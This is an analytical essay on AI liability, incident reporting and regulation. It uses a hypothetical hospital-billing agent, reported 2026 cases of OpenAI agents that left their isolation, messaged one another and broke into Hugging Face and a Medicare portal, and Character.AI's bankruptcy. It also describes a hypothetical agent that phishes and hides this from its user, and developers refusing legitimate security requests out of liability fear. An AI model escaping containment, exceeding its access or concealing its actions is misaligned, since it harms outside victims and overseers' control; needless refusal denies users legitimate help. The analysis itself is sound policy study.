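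To know enough about a frontier system to judge its safety, somebody has to be inside the company. An embedded evaluator is an outside expert who works there with access to its staff and records. In October 2026, an Australian parliamentary committee recommended that the government place independent experts inside leading AI companies to report safety findings and incidents, according to Xinhua's *Australian inquiry calls for independent safety checks of AI companies* (2026). The committee also thought Australia should let a company train a new model there only if the company gave security agencies access to it at an early stage.

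Ball doubts that government agencies would do any of this well. Public pay scales and slow hiring make experts hard to recruit, although Ball concedes that the British and American AI institutes hired able people. Congress has underfunded the American agency that enforces export controls on AI chips, even though both parties have supported it, and the agency works with outdated computer systems. Companies may also withhold commercially sensitive information from an agency that might use it against them. This worry applies mainly to voluntary sharing, and it is a reason to give an agency the legal power to demand information or, as Ball would prefer, to send the information to a neutral private body. Officials who depend on a company for information may also come to see things its way, though that is a problem of influence as well as knowledge.

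### What can discovery bring out?

Discovery doesn't depend on trust, because lawyers can question engineers under oath and a judge can punish a company for destroying records it had a duty to keep. In American federal courts, and under similar rules in most state courts, discovery covers any material relevant to the case and proportionate to its needs, unless a privilege such as lawyer-client confidentiality protects it.

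The hospital's lawyers could ask for every message in which an employee mentioned stray passwords. They might find that an engineer proposed a test and a manager rejected it because it would delay the release by a month. That exchange would show what the developer knew about the risk, which precaution it had considered and how much delay it expected the precaution to cause. An incident report to an agency would probably include none of this, because the developer writes the report. Public investigators can often issue subpoenas too, so the main difference is motive. The hospital's lawyers may be working for a share of the damages, while an official responsible for a whole industry has less reason to read one engineer's messages.

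But legal discovery begins only after harm has occurred and someone has sued. A near miss gives nobody much to sue for, even if it reveals more about the danger than an accident would. A victim may also have reasons not to sue. Hugging Face joined OpenAI in investigating the July break-in and entered an OpenAI programme that gives trusted defenders access to its models. In OpenAI's announcement, Hugging Face's chief executive thanked the company for its collaboration.

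Even when a victim sues, the public may learn little. Judges often let the parties keep sensitive documents confidential during a case, and a settlement can keep the findings private afterwards. Ball points out that few tort claims reach trial, so almost none end with a court establishing the facts or setting a precedent. Without access to the findings, a regulator or another developer could repeat an inquiry that someone had already completed.

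The volume of data is a newer obstacle. Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* reports that in October 2026 OpenAI was spending more than $500,000 a day to have AI models search about 50 petabytes of its own records for signs of misbehaviour. Eight days of that would cost as much as the hospital's entire $4 million loss, so a judge who had to keep discovery proportionate to the claim would not order such a search. VandeHei and Allen (2026), in *Behind the Curtain*, note that AI also makes it easier for lawyers to search a company's files, so the cost may fall. For now, a plaintiff would do best to ask a narrow question, which requires knowing enough to frame one.

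### Who knew what in 2026?

In 2026, agents that OpenAI was training or testing got into other organisations' computers. In the best-documented cases, the victims were Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data, and Services Australia, which runs the country's public health insurance programme, Medicare. Both cases show how soon a developer learned about harm from its own systems and told anyone else.

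OpenAI saw the first signs of the Hugging Face incident in late May. According to OpenAI, an internal team saw agents reach the internet without permission and leave messages for one another, although the company had meant them to work in isolation. OpenAI opened a security incident on 5 July, after the outage, but the leaders of that response did not know about the message board or grasp its importance. The evaluations resumed. Agents broke into Hugging Face on 11 July and continued the intrusion until 13 July.

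Hugging Face's own staff and software detected the intrusion and stopped it. On 16 July, the company announced that an autonomous AI agent had attacked it, but did not say whose agent it was. A security alert at OpenAI on 19 July led to an investigation, which the next day linked OpenAI's agents to the attack. By then Hugging Face had already called the FBI, according to people who spoke to Reuters for *Its AI agent spent days hacking a company*, published in The Straits Times. OpenAI said the story contained several inaccuracies but did not respond when Reuters asked what they were. The public learned of OpenAI's involvement on 21 July.

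OpenAI's first announcement said that its security team had "discovered this anomalous activity internally" and did not mention the warning signs in May. The company disclosed those signs in a longer report on 26 August and conceded that some early signals could have led it to respond sooner, according to Metz and Stone's *OpenAI says it could have reacted sooner to prevent AI hack*. METR and Redwood Research, two outside research groups, published their own 91-page analysis the same day. But according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026), OpenAI had asked them to examine only the events of 7 to 13 July, a period that excluded its earliest warning signs.

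In September, Jonas Wiedermann-Moeller, an independent researcher in Germany, found that OpenAI's agents had taken over two Hugging Face user accounts and used them to probe the site as early as 13 May. OpenAI had disclosed part of this in August, but researchers thought the activity went further than its report described. The Straits Times' *OpenAI's rogue agents probed Hugging Face for weaknesses* also reports that the company acknowledged some other incidents only after outsiders had made them public.

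In the Medicare case, nobody outside OpenAI noticed the breach. On 19 June, Australian time, an agent researching medical spending broke into a Medicare statistics portal and retrieved non-public information. OpenAI's security team had documented the incident by 12 August, after a review covering billions of agent runs, according to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach*. The company waited another four weeks, until 10 September, to email Services Australia, and used an address for security tips from the public. Staff there saw the email about 36 hours later. The prime minister's office and Australia's AI Safety Institute learned of the breach nine days after the email arrived. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese made it public on 24 September, 97 days after it happened.

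OpenAI said it had found no evidence that the agent accessed patient records. Its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, told the parliamentary committee that the company had wanted to learn more before speaking to those affected, but now thought it better to report with partial information. He agreed that Australia might never have discovered the breach without OpenAI's email. Albanese said the government's investigation would examine why its systems had missed the breach, according to Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026).

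These incidents support only part of Weil's argument. OpenAI had by far the best evidence in both cases, and no government agency found out on its own. But having the evidence did not mean that OpenAI understood it. One team saw the agents misbehave, another dealt with the damage six weeks later, and the victim caught the resulting break-in before OpenAI knew that its own agents were responsible. People familiar with the company's practices told Reuters that it often runs several evaluations at once, which sometimes produce data faster than employees can follow. Other companies face the same problem. Chris Painter, METR's president, told a Senate hearing that the speed and volume of agents' work often make detailed human supervision impossible, so companies use AI systems to monitor other AI systems (Krishnan, 2026, *Senators Press for Liability and Transparency After 'Rogue AI' Incident*).

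A reporting duty could have alerted officials sooner in both cases. If OpenAI had owed Australia a report within 15 days of discovering the Medicare breach, the report would have been due about 27 August, two weeks before the company's email. But OpenAI had already taken up to 54 days to discover the breach, and a deadline that starts at discovery would not have shortened that delay. The duty could have mattered more in the Hugging Face case. A report within 15 days of what the internal team saw in late May would have reached officials in the first half of June, a month before the break-in. But someone would have had to recognise it as a reportable incident, which is far from certain under SB 53's definition.

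Officials could have acted on either report without understanding how a frontier model works. They needed someone to read it promptly and know whom to tell, and Services Australia did not do this well. OpenAI and Anthropic told the Australian parliament that they would welcome a duty to report and acknowledged that the decision to notify was currently up to them, according to The Standard's *Australia to mandate AI breach reporting, create regulator after OpenAI breach*. On 10 November, Albanese promised mandatory reporting and a regulator that could evaluate models itself, with legislation to follow in 2027. The official recommendation is only that the government "consider" mandatory reporting, as Bot Mutiny's *Australia to Require AI Incident Reporting and Weigh Criminal Law Changes* (2026) notes. The government published the recommendations but kept the review's findings private, so public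 investigations, like settlements, can keep information from outsiders.

### Does liability punish candour?

A developer that fears lawsuits might say less about the risks of its systems. Proof that a company foresaw a danger and went ahead can help a plaintiff establish negligence and claim punitive damages. AI companies have published more warnings about their own products than almost any other industry. VandeHei and Allen argue that the most honest companies therefore create the most evidence against themselves, and they expect company lawyers to push for less candour. If they are right, liability could reduce the information that everyone outside the companies relies on.

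The worry that liability would discourage companies from issuing public warnings seems overstated. A chief executive's remark that AI could be catastrophic is almost no evidence of whether a billing agent would use an old password. A risk can also be foreseeable because other developers or academic researchers have described it, so a company's silence wouldn't protect it. Under product liability, a manufacturer can also be liable for failing to warn about a danger it knew of. VandeHei and Allen say lawyers for the AI companies will undoubtedly argue that the companies warned people often and took pains to protect them.

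The danger is greater for what employees write and test inside the company. If an engineer runs a new test and the agent fails it, the result may become the plaintiff's best exhibit, which would not exist if nobody had run the test. A jury can find a company negligent for skipping a test that every careful developer uses, but it can hardly blame the company for failing to invent one. Frontier safety work consists largely of inventing such tests, so lawyers' caution could do the most damage here. Strict liability would help, because the developer would pay for the harm whether or not it had seen the warning, and could only gain by finding the problem early. Weil's punitive damages might bring the problem back, because a jury could use an internal memo estimating the chance of a catastrophe to set the award, and a nervous company might decide not to write one.

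The events of 2026 don't show how strong this effect is. Although lawsuits were an obvious possibility, OpenAI publicly admitted that it could have acted sooner, so the threat of liability clearly didn't silence it. It also waited four weeks to tell Australia what it knew. Kwon said the company wanted more facts first, which may well be true, but a company following cautious legal advice would have behaved the same way.

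The law can protect some kinds of candour. American courts generally don't let a plaintiff use a repair made after an accident to prove negligence, because otherwise companies might hesitate to make repairs. They often admit the investigation that led to the repair, however. SB 53 exempts incident reports from public-records requests, which should make developers less reluctant to file them. Fines can discourage reporting just as damages can. Australia expects to give companies some protection from penalties if they report on time, according to HeadTopics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties*. Such protection encourages a company to report what it has found, but a company that never looks has nothing to report and misses no deadline. To cover that company, the reporting period would have to start when a reasonably careful developer would have noticed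 the problem, and someone, probably a court, would have to decide when that was.

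## Does the threat of damages make developers more careful?

The prospect of paying damages might give a developer a reason to look for problems it hasn't noticed, because a problem that nobody found before release can still lead to a lawsuit. A reporting duty gives it little reason to do so.

### How a future lawsuit changes a decision today

Suppose that before the billing agent's release, its developer's engineers estimate a 10% chance that it will ruin a hospital's servers in the coming year, causing a $4 million loss. The expected harm is $400,000. If nobody can sue, none of that appears in the developer's accounts. If the developer expects to pay for the damage, the $400,000 becomes a business cost, which a manager can compare with the cost of preventing the accident.

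One engineer points out that the agent doesn't need the function it uses to search old files for passwords. Removing the function would cost $40,000 and cut the chance of an accident to 2%. That would save $320,000 in expected damages, so the developer removes it. An official who had never seen the agent's design might have required a $150,000 test that reduced the risk by the same amount. Weil expects liability to make developers use what they know in this way.

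The threat of damages can make a developer more careful only if somebody at the company estimates the risk, the estimate reaches a person who can change the release, and that person expects a lawsuit. At OpenAI in 2026, one team saw agents misbehave in May and a different team dealt with the outage in July. The threat gives a company a financial reason to get such warnings to the right people, but the company may still fail to do so.

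### The Hand test

The best-known formula for deciding which precautions reasonable care requires comes from Judge Learned Hand. In *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947), he had to decide whether a barge that broke loose in New York Harbor should have had an attendant on board. He reasoned that an owner is careless to omit a precaution if

B < P × L

where B is the burden of the precaution, P the probability of the accident and L the loss it would cause. Economists usually read P as the amount by which the precaution lowers the probability.

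Removing the password function costs $40,000 and lowers the probability of a $4 million loss by eight percentage points. It prevents $320,000 of expected harm, so the developer should do it. Having a person approve every login might eliminate the remaining 2% chance, but if it costs $500,000 and prevents only $80,000 of expected harm, a developer that leaves it out is not negligent. Jurors seldom do this arithmetic, but the risk, gravity and burden they weigh correspond to Hand's three terms.

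| | Cost of precautions | Expected damages under negligence | Expected damages under strict liability |
|---|---|---|---|
| No precaution | $0 | $400,000 | $400,000 |
| Remove the function | $40,000 | $0 | $80,000 |
| Remove it and approve every login | $540,000 | $0 | $0 |

Under both rules, the developer's cheapest option is to remove the function and take no further precautions. Negligence and strict liability therefore lead to the same choice among known precautions, provided the court applies the Hand test accurately. But the hospital bears the remaining $80,000 of expected harm under negligence, while the developer bears it under strict liability.

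### What strict liability adds

Suppose the developer could spend $50,000 on research into a new kind of monitor that would cut the remaining chance of an accident from 2% to 0.5%, preventing $60,000 of expected harm. Under strict liability the developer would save that $60,000 in expected damages, so the research is worth doing. Under negligence it already expects to pay no damages, so the research only costs it money.

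In principle, the Hand test covers the monitor too, since $50,000 is less than $60,000. But the hospital would have to convince a jury that a reasonable developer would have invented something that did not exist. Weil argues that negligence therefore requires only well-established safety practices. Before GPT-5 was released, he gave the example of someone who bypasses its safeguards to run a huge internet scam. If OpenAI had done all the standard training and testing, he wrote, it would probably not be liable, even if its engineers knew the safeguards were unlikely to hold.

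A developer can't always defend itself against a negligence claim by pointing to what its competitors do, because a whole industry can be careless. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), Judge Learned Hand found tugboats unseaworthy because they had no working radio to receive storm warnings, although most tugs at the time had none. But the radios were already on sale, so the case doesn't show that a court would expect a developer to invent a new precaution.

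Strict liability doesn't fully reward invention either. If the monitor cost $100,000 to develop, no developer would pay that to save $60,000, even if ten developers could use the monitor and together prevent $600,000 of harm. Weil accepts that safety research has this problem and suggests prizes and other subsidies for such research.

The other advantage of strict liability is that it reduces how much of a risky activity a firm carries on, by raising prices. Shavell (1980), in *Strict Liability versus Negligence*, gives the example of taxis. Under strict liability, fares rise by the expected cost of injuries to pedestrians, and people take fewer rides. In the AI case, a second billing company might want the agent, and its use would add another $80,000 of expected harm to outsiders. If the deal is worth only $50,000 to the developer and the customer together, they will go ahead under negligence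 and leave society $30,000 worse off. Under strict liability, the developer would have to add $80,000 to the price, and the customer would decline.

A court hearing a negligence case would be unlikely to ask whether that second deal should have gone ahead. Weil (2025), in *The case for AI liability*, gives the example of an SUV driver who runs over a pedestrian. The court asks whether the driver was drunk, texting or speeding, but not whether the trip was worth the risk or whether a lighter car would have done. Weil expects courts to ask whether an AI company used established safety methods, but not whether it should have built such a system at all.

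Shavell's argument is strongest when the victims are strangers to the seller, as the hospital was. Customers who understand a risk count it as part of the price and buy less, whatever the liability rule. The argument is weaker when victims can also reduce the danger. Shavell proves that no liability rule based on care and harm can give both sides the right incentive to limit risky activity, because that would require each side to bear the whole loss. Strict liability is then the better choice if it matters more for the injurer to cut back than for the victim to do so. That is probably true of the billing agent, since a hospital can delete old passwords but can't easily stop using computers.

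### Frazier and Weil

If Calo is right that courts are unlikely under current law to impose strict liability on AI makers they see as socially useful, any broad move to strict liability would probably need legislation. Without it, plaintiffs will have to show that a developer was careless in testing, release, monitoring or safeguards, which is harder while the industry's norms are still forming. Calo nevertheless told Axios in August 2026 that negligence law can push companies toward stronger testing and controls, much as it has in computer security.

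A Rhode Island bill, SB 358, which Weil helped to design, would go part of the way. In his example, a user tells an AI agent to start a profitable internet business. The agent decides that the easiest method is to send phishing emails and steal people's identities, and it hides this from the user. Under current law, the victims would have to identify a specific precaution that the developer should have taken and that would have prevented the theft. Under the bill, the developer would be liable if the victims showed that the conduct would be a tort if a human did it, and that neither the user nor any firm that had modified the model intended it or could reasonably have foreseen it. Some torts depend on the wrongdoer's state of mind, so a court would presume that the AI had the state of mind it would infer in a person who behaved the same way. The developer could try to rebut that presumption.

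Kevin Frazier, a fellow in AI innovation and law at the University of Texas, criticised the bill in AI Frontiers in June 2025. He wrote that it could hold developers liable even if they had taken considerable care, and that it was premature to rely heavily on any kind of tort liability. In his view, judges without technical training could steer AI development in unintended directions, and nobody has settled what phrases such as "unreasonable risk" require of a developer, or who should decide. Small firms also lack the compliance teams that large laboratories have to follow dozens of different state laws. He worried that companies would produce paperwork instead of making AI safer, and he wanted Congress to prevent the states from adopting different rules.

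Weil replied eight days later. He agreed that governments know little about managing AI risks and that negligence has serious limits, but he drew the opposite conclusion. Officials need some agreement about how large a risk is before they can write a rule, and experts disagree widely about the size of AI's risks. Strict liability doesn't require that agreement. A developer that thinks its system is safe should expect to pay very little in damages, and it will pay very little if it is right. Weil also thought Frazier exaggerated the problem of fifty state laws, because the basic elements of negligence are similar in every state and strict liability has no compliance requirements that could vary.

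Frazier's objections apply much more to negligence and detailed state regulation than to strict liability. A jury applying strict liability doesn't have to decide how much testing was reasonable, so the judge's lack of expertise matters less. The jury still has to decide what caused the harm and what the harm was worth, and states could differ on both, as well as on whether the developer or the deployer pays. Weil himself sees an argument for a single federal liability rule. His claim that liability works despite disagreement is true only once the rule exists, and legislators who can't agree on how dangerous AI is may not agree to make developers strictly liable for it. If a developer is too optimistic about the danger, the mistake is discovered only after an accident.

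### Would liability discourage useful AI?

The standard economic objection to making developers pay for harm is that they don't receive all the benefits of their work. Suppose an agent would produce $10 million in total benefits, of which the developer would earn $2 million, and $3 million in expected harm to outsiders. Releasing it would give society an expected net gain of $7 million, but a developer that had to pay for the harm would expect to lose $1 million, so it would not release the agent.

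Weil replies that a government that wants more useful AI should subsidise it directly, because letting developers harm strangers without paying for it is a poorly targeted subsidy. Congress already spends billions of dollars on grants and tax credits. Weil also argues that the objection matters only if developers can't make their systems much safer at a reasonable cost. If $500,000 of precautions would cut the expected harm in the example from $3 million to $1 million, the developer would release the safer agent and make a profit of $500,000 even under full liability.

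The first reply works in theory, but a grant for medical AI doesn't support a useful billing agent, and legislators could adopt strict liability without increasing the subsidies. The second depends on the technology. Weil also argues that, for the same reduction in risk, regulation would hold back innovation at least as much as liability would, because some rules will cost a lot and achieve little.

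Liability can also reduce innovation by reducing the number of companies. Lyons (2025), in *The Risks of AI-Specific Liability Regimes*, predicts that special liability rules for AI would deter people from adopting it and favour well-funded companies over start-ups and non-profits. This is plausible, since one large judgment could bankrupt a small company. The objection is weaker for frontier models, because very few small companies train them.

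### Would developers become too cautious?

A developer that fears lawsuits might block requests that it ought to allow. Suppose a hospital's security team asks an agent to find every password left unprotected on its network, and the answer is worth $1,000 to the hospital. Suppose also that one in 10,000 people who make such requests is an attacker who will do $4 million of damage. The expected harm is $400 per request, which is less than the benefit, so the agent should answer. But if the developer is liable for the damage and earns $2 from each answer, it will refuse all such requests.

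The developer could charge much more for such requests or check who is asking. OpenAI already gives trusted defenders special access to its models. But checks will never be perfect, and a student with a good reason to ask may be refused. A regulator that was blamed for every accident but got no credit for useful answers would have the same bias, so this is a drawback of both regulation and liability.

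Slight uncertainty about what a court will require can increase this caution, as in Kolstad and colleagues' model. Strict liability removes that uncertainty, but the developer still has the same reason to refuse the security team.

### What if executives ignore the risk?

The calculation also goes wrong if the developer's executives are too optimistic. If they think the chance of ruined servers is 1% when it is really 10%, and that removing the password function would cut it to 0.2%, they will expect to save only $32,000 in damages and won't spend $40,000 to remove the function. Executives may also care less about a judgment that will arrive years later, when they may have left the company.

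Weil would deal with this by requiring developers to carry liability insurance, with more cover for more dangerous capabilities. An insurer that believed the 10% estimate would charge at least $400,000 to cover the agent with the password function, and perhaps $80,000 plus expenses without it. Even executives who doubted the risk would see before release that removing the function saved money. If a developer could neither buy cover nor persuade investors to set aside enough capital, it couldn't deploy the system. Weil admits that this requirement is partly advance regulation. It also shifts the problem of estimating the risk to the insurer, which has to judge a new system without a long record of accidents. Insurance adds very little if the insurer underestimates the risk too.

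### Evidence from workplace injuries

American employers have long had to pay for workplace injuries and undergo government inspection. Under workers' compensation, insurance pays an injured worker a set benefit regardless of fault, and the worker usually gives up the right to sue the employer. A large employer's premium depends closely on its own injury record. The system therefore resembles strict liability with limited awards.

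Viscusi and Moore (1989), in *Promoting Safety Through Workers' Compensation*, combined a 1982 survey of American households with federal data on deaths at work. They estimated that without workers' compensation, death rates would rise by more than 20%. Generous benefits could make workers less careful, but the effect of higher premiums on employers seemed to outweigh that. In a later overview for Econlib, Kip Viscusi put the figure at 27%. He noted that this assumes nothing would replace workers' compensation, though lawsuits or higher wages for dangerous jobs might. Both figures estimate the effect of removing the whole system, which goes far beyond what the data could show directly.

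Viscusi compared this with the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), the federal agency that sets and enforces workplace safety rules. Some economists estimate that its rules have reduced injuries by 2–4% at most. He explains the difference mostly by the amounts of money involved. Employers paid $26 billion in workers' compensation premiums in 2001, about 170 times the $149 million in OSHA penalties in 2002.

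Later research has been more favourable to inspections. Levine, Toffel and Johnson (2012), in *Randomized government safety inspections reduce worker injuries with no detectable job loss*, compared 409 California workplaces chosen at random for inspection with 409 similar workplaces that were eligible but not chosen. Relative to the others, the inspected workplaces had a 9.4% fall in injury rates (plausible range 2% to 18%) and a 26% fall in the cost of injuries. The study found no sign that inspections reduced employment or sales. Johnson, Levine and Toffel (2023), in *Improving Regulatory Effectiveness through Better Targeting*, studied a federal OSHA programme that also assigned some inspections at random. Each inspection led to 9% fewer serious injuries over the next five years, and OSHA could have prevented up to twice as many injuries by choosing workplaces better.

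The 9% and 2–4% figures are compatible because the first is the effect of an inspection on the inspected workplace, and the second is the effect of OSHA on the whole economy, where most workplaces aren't inspected in a given year. *Occupational safety and health enforcement tools for preventing occupational diseases and injuries*, a systematic review, concludes that inspections reduce injuries in the long term, but that the evidence is of low quality and the effect of fines is uncertain. Another review found that inspections ending in citations or penalties do reduce injuries, according to AWCBC, the association of Canadian workers' compensation boards.

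The 27% and the inspection results aren't comparable enough to show that liability works about ten times as well as regulation. The 27% is a statistical estimate of the effect of a $26 billion system, while the inspection studies measured the effect of a single visit, with much stronger methods. A regulator whose fines were as large as the premiums might achieve as much. The European Commission's fines for AI developers can rise with their worldwide turnover, so an AI regulator doesn't have to be as financially weak as OSHA was.

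Charging firms for injuries can also change what they do after an accident more than it prevents accidents. In Ontario, employers receive a rebate or pay a surcharge depending on the cost of their workers' claims. The Institute for Work & Health studied 21,558 firms there from 1998 to 2007. Firms with more money at stake had fewer claims for lost working time, but they had more claims without lost time, more denied claims, and no fewer claims for permanent impairment. The firms may have helped injured employees by finding them lighter work, or just discouraged them from staying at home, and the researchers couldn't tell which. Tompa, Hogg-Johnson and colleagues then looked at what happened after Ontario raised the stakes for all these firms in 2004, in *Financial incentives of experience rating in workers' compensation* (2013). Claim rates fell, even for permanent impairments, but they had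 already been falling before the change.

An AI developer could similarly reduce what it pays without making the servers any safer. It could write contracts that make the billing company responsible, settle quickly and confidentially, or dispute that its agent was ever in the network.

### Evidence from medicine

Many doctors in the United States say they practise defensively because of negligence claims. *The Ecology of Defensive Medicine and Malpractice Litigation* distinguishes positive defensive medicine, which means extra tests and procedures, from negative, which means refusing to perform risky procedures. In *Malpractice Liability and Defensive Medicine*, a national survey of neurosurgeons, 72% said they ordered scans solely for defensive purposes. But doctors who dislike malpractice law have a reason to exaggerate its effects, so it is better to look at what doctors do when patients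 can't sue.

Frakes and Gruber (2019) found such patients in the US Military Health System. Active-duty personnel treated at military hospitals cannot sue for malpractice. Their families can, and so can active-duty personnel treated at civilian hospitals. The study used the records of nearly 12 million people from 2003 to 2013. Because military and civilian hospitals differ in other ways, the economists took the difference between active-duty patients treated on and off base and subtracted the same difference among patients who could sue in either place. They also looked at what happened when military hospitals closed and active-duty patients had to go to hospitals they could sue.

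By either method, inpatient spending was about 5% lower when patients couldn't sue. Diagnostic testing was 22% lower, according to NBER's *Medical Spending Is Higher When Doctors Can Be Sued* (2018). The researchers found no evidence that patients who couldn't sue had worse outcomes in measures such as deaths and readmissions. They call the evidence on spending "suggestive", and it may not apply widely outside the military system, because military doctors are more likely to be salaried than other American doctors and active-duty personnel are healthier than the general population.

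Liability therefore seems to have changed what the doctors did, but the researchers found no measurable benefit from the additional care. This is evidence against assuming that more precaution means more safety. Malpractice law may still be useful, because even the immune doctors had trained and worked in a profession whose habits had developed under the threat of lawsuits.

### What carries over to AI developers

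The more encouraging evidence comes from workers' compensation, which pays without proof of fault, and the discouraging evidence comes from medicine, where patients must prove negligence. Most people harmed by AI would also have to prove negligence under current American law. This supports Weil's view that the law should change, and it is a reason not to expect too much of existing law. But workers' compensation also pays almost automatically. Under strict liability for AI, the hospital would not have to prove fault, but it might still spend years proving that an AI agent was behind the login.

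Large AI developers should respond to costs at least as well as large employers do. They can pay for most accidents on the scale of the hospital's, and they employ people who can estimate a risk and redesign a product. Harms that exceed what the company is worth are a separate problem. Developers also have less reason than doctors to run pointless tests, because a developer pays for its own computing time and loses sales while it waits, whereas the patient or an insurer usually pays for a doctor's unnecessary scan. Developers seem more likely to overreact by refusing useful requests, since users bear most of the harm from that.

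Viscusi thinks lawsuits encourage companies to prevent sudden accidents but not diseases that nobody anticipated. Asbestos companies faced claims decades after workers had breathed the dust, under legal doctrines that the companies could not have predicted. The destruction of servers by an AI agent is more like a sudden accident. If an AI system causes gradual harm that people understand only years later, the developer won't have considered it when deciding what to release.

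Workplace accidents are common and fairly similar from year to year, so an employer with several thousand workers, and its insurer, can see whether a new guard on a machine has reduced injuries. A frontier developer may have only a few serious accidents, each involving a different model, so it can learn little from a year without a lawsuit about whether its precautions work. There are also too few developers for researchers to randomly assign liability to half of them and compare the results. If a developer tests more after a lawsuit, it may be reacting to the lawsuit, the newspapers, its customers or a regulator.

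Some AI risks may have no known precaution comparable to a machine guard. Strict liability would then mainly make developers wait. Weil accepts this, and says that the responsible course may be to hold a dangerous model back until safety methods improve. But competition can make waiting far more expensive for a developer than for society. Suppose a month's delay would avoid $20 million of expected harm and cost the developer $50 million in profit, but $45 million of that profit would go to a rival with a safer system. Society would gain $20 million by waiting and lose only $5 million. The developer would still release the model now, even if it expected to pay for all the harm. Weil counts such races among the problems liability doesn't solve, and suggests international coordination and antitrust exemptions to slow them down.

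## What happens when the harm exceeds what the developer can pay, or no one can sue?

The threat of damages makes a developer careful only if it expects to pay them. Suppose a developer worth $2 billion is about to release a model with a 1% chance of doing $10 billion of damage. The expected harm is $100 million, so a $50 million precaution that removed the risk would be worth buying. But the developer is judgment-proof beyond the $2 billion it owns (the asset limit in Shavell's model), so it expects to lose only $20 million. It won't buy the precaution, even if it knows the risk exactly and is certain the victims will sue.

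Victims can usually collect only what the company itself can pay, because its shareholders normally lose only what they invested. A company can lower that limit, for example by releasing a risky product through a subsidiary that owns very little, although courts sometimes let victims reach the parent. Liability gives the weakest incentive to prevent harm when a company is close to failure, because managers with three months of cash left have little reason to worry about a lawsuit that will take three years.

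### Character.AI's bankruptcy

In 2021, two former Google engineers founded Character Technologies, the company behind the chatbot platform Character.AI. The platform's users talk to artificial characters, many modelled on film stars or cartoon figures. The company was valued at $1 billion in 2023, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Disney strikes $20-million deal for Character.ai's assets*. PYMNTS's *Character AI Files for Bankruptcy and Signs $20 Million Disney Deal* (2026) reports that Google then hired the founders as part of a $2.7 billion licensing deal. Families later sued over the deaths and self-harm of children who had used the chatbots. On 12 October 2026 the company filed for Chapter 11 bankruptcy, which lets a company keep operating while a court supervises its debts and the sale of its assets.

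Character.AI estimated both its assets and its debts at between $50 million and $100 million, according to CNA's *Character.AI files for bankruptcy, agrees to sell some assets for $20 million* (2026). That range is too wide to show whether it owed more than it had. It had been losing $8–9 million a month. Kentucky and Pennsylvania were suing it, and the US government and authorities in Britain, Italy, Russia and Australia were investigating it, according to CNA's *US states seek children's data protections in Character.AI bankruptcy*. It had reached preliminary settlements with five families, but F-NEWS's *Character.AI ist insolvent*, citing Reuters, reports that these were neither final nor paid, and their size is unknown.

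A bankruptcy filing generally stops private lawsuits against the company, so a family with a claim has to wait with the other creditors. A state, by contrast, can usually continue a case to make the company change its conduct, but it can't collect a money judgment from the company's assets during the bankruptcy, as the National Law Review's *From Chatbots to Chapter 11* explains. A state can also lose its claim for money later. In the bankruptcy of the genetic-testing company 23andMe, the court made California drop its monetary claims once the company had an approved plan, according to the law firm Paul, Weiss (2026).

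Before Character.AI filed for bankruptcy, its investment banker approached 28 possible buyers. They liked the product and its users, but the lawsuits and investigations put them off. Disney agreed to pay $20 million for a permanent, non-exclusive licence to the technology and insisted that the deal go through bankruptcy, according to Business Standard's *Disney offers jobs to Character.AI staff after chatbot startup's bankruptcy*. Disney also asked for an order barring claims against it over Character.AI's past conduct. Bankruptcy courts can give a buyer broad protection from such claims, but not from claims over harm the buyer itself causes after the sale.

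Disney had already hired 66 of Character.ai's 86 employees and was expected to pay them $180 million over three years, nine times the price of the licence, according to Realtid's *Disney tog 66 av 86 anställda*, which cites Reuters. *Judge to overrule 40 states' objections to Character.ai's Disney sale rules* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the attorneys general of 40 states and the District of Columbia objected to the rules for the sale. The states complained that the hiring had made it harder for anyone else to bid. The judge overruled them and approved the rules on 4 November, but postponed a decision on the releases from liability that Disney and the former employees had negotiated.

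A second buyer, an affiliate of the investment firm Octave, made a baseline offer of $10 million for the app, according to Russ (2026), in *Character.AI's Ch. 11 Bidder OK'd After Identity Revealed*. On 2 December, Character.AI announced that Smirks and Pangs, a new company backed by Octave, would pay $24.7 million in cash, and that other parts of the bid brought its value to $32 million. The buyer will not receive the accounts or data of users under 18, according to CNA's *Character.ai to sell app and ongoing business for $24.7 million cash*. The two sales would raise $44.7 million in cash, about as much as the company had been losing every five months. Neither sale had the court's final approval on 3 December, when attorneys general asked the judge to postpone the hearing by a week, according to Geoghegan (2026), in *State AGs Seek Delay Of Character.AI's Ch. 11 Sale Hearing*.

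The lawsuits probably weren't the only cause of Character.AI's bankruptcy. The company said in its filings that legal costs contributed but that the business was unsustainable even without them (Koebler, 2026, *Character.ai's Bankruptcy Documents Show the Economics of AI Don't Work*). There is also no evidence that its managers took less care because they expected to go bankrupt. The company stopped teenagers from talking to its chatbots in 2025 (Engadget, *Character.AI reaches a deal to sell what's left of its brand*). Because the families' settlements are secret and no court has put a figure on the states' claims, nobody outside the case can calculate how much of the harm will go uncompensated.

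But the case does show how little an AI company can leave for people with claims against it. If a chemical company's managers resign, its creditors can still sell the plant. Much of Character.AI's value was in its engineers, who were free to leave, and the $180 million that Disney will pay them won't go to the families. Most of the $2.7 billion from Google was also gone. Two years of losses at the recent rate would have used up about $200 million, and press reports at the time of the deal indicated that much of the rest went to shareholders. Claimants can try to recover money from others. The Kentucky Attorney General's *Complaint* names the two founders personally, and the families also sued Google, which joined the settlements and can afford to pay its share.

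Asbestos provides clearer examples of claims that exceeded a company's assets. Johns-Manville, the largest American asbestos producer, filed for bankruptcy in 1982 while it was still solvent and had about $2 billion in assets, because it expected tens of thousands more lawsuits. The court approved a trust to pay victims, including people who had not yet fallen ill. The trust started paying in 1988 and was short of cash within two years. For several years from 2001, it paid 5% of the value of each approved claim. Dozens of other asbestos companies went bankrupt, and lawyers turned to firms that had less to do with asbestos but could still pay. A victim's compensation therefore depended heavily on which companies were still in business, and those that had profited most from asbestos often paid only a fraction of what they owed.

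### When a rich developer still doesn't pay

Even a developer with plenty of money pays nothing if the victims can't prove that it caused the harm. Suppose a gang uses a chatbot to write software that shuts down a water company's pumps, then deletes the records. Five developers sell models that could have helped, and each is equally likely to be responsible. The water company has to show that a particular developer more likely than not caused the damage, but the chance for each one is only 20%. It will lose all five cases, even though one of the defendants contributed.

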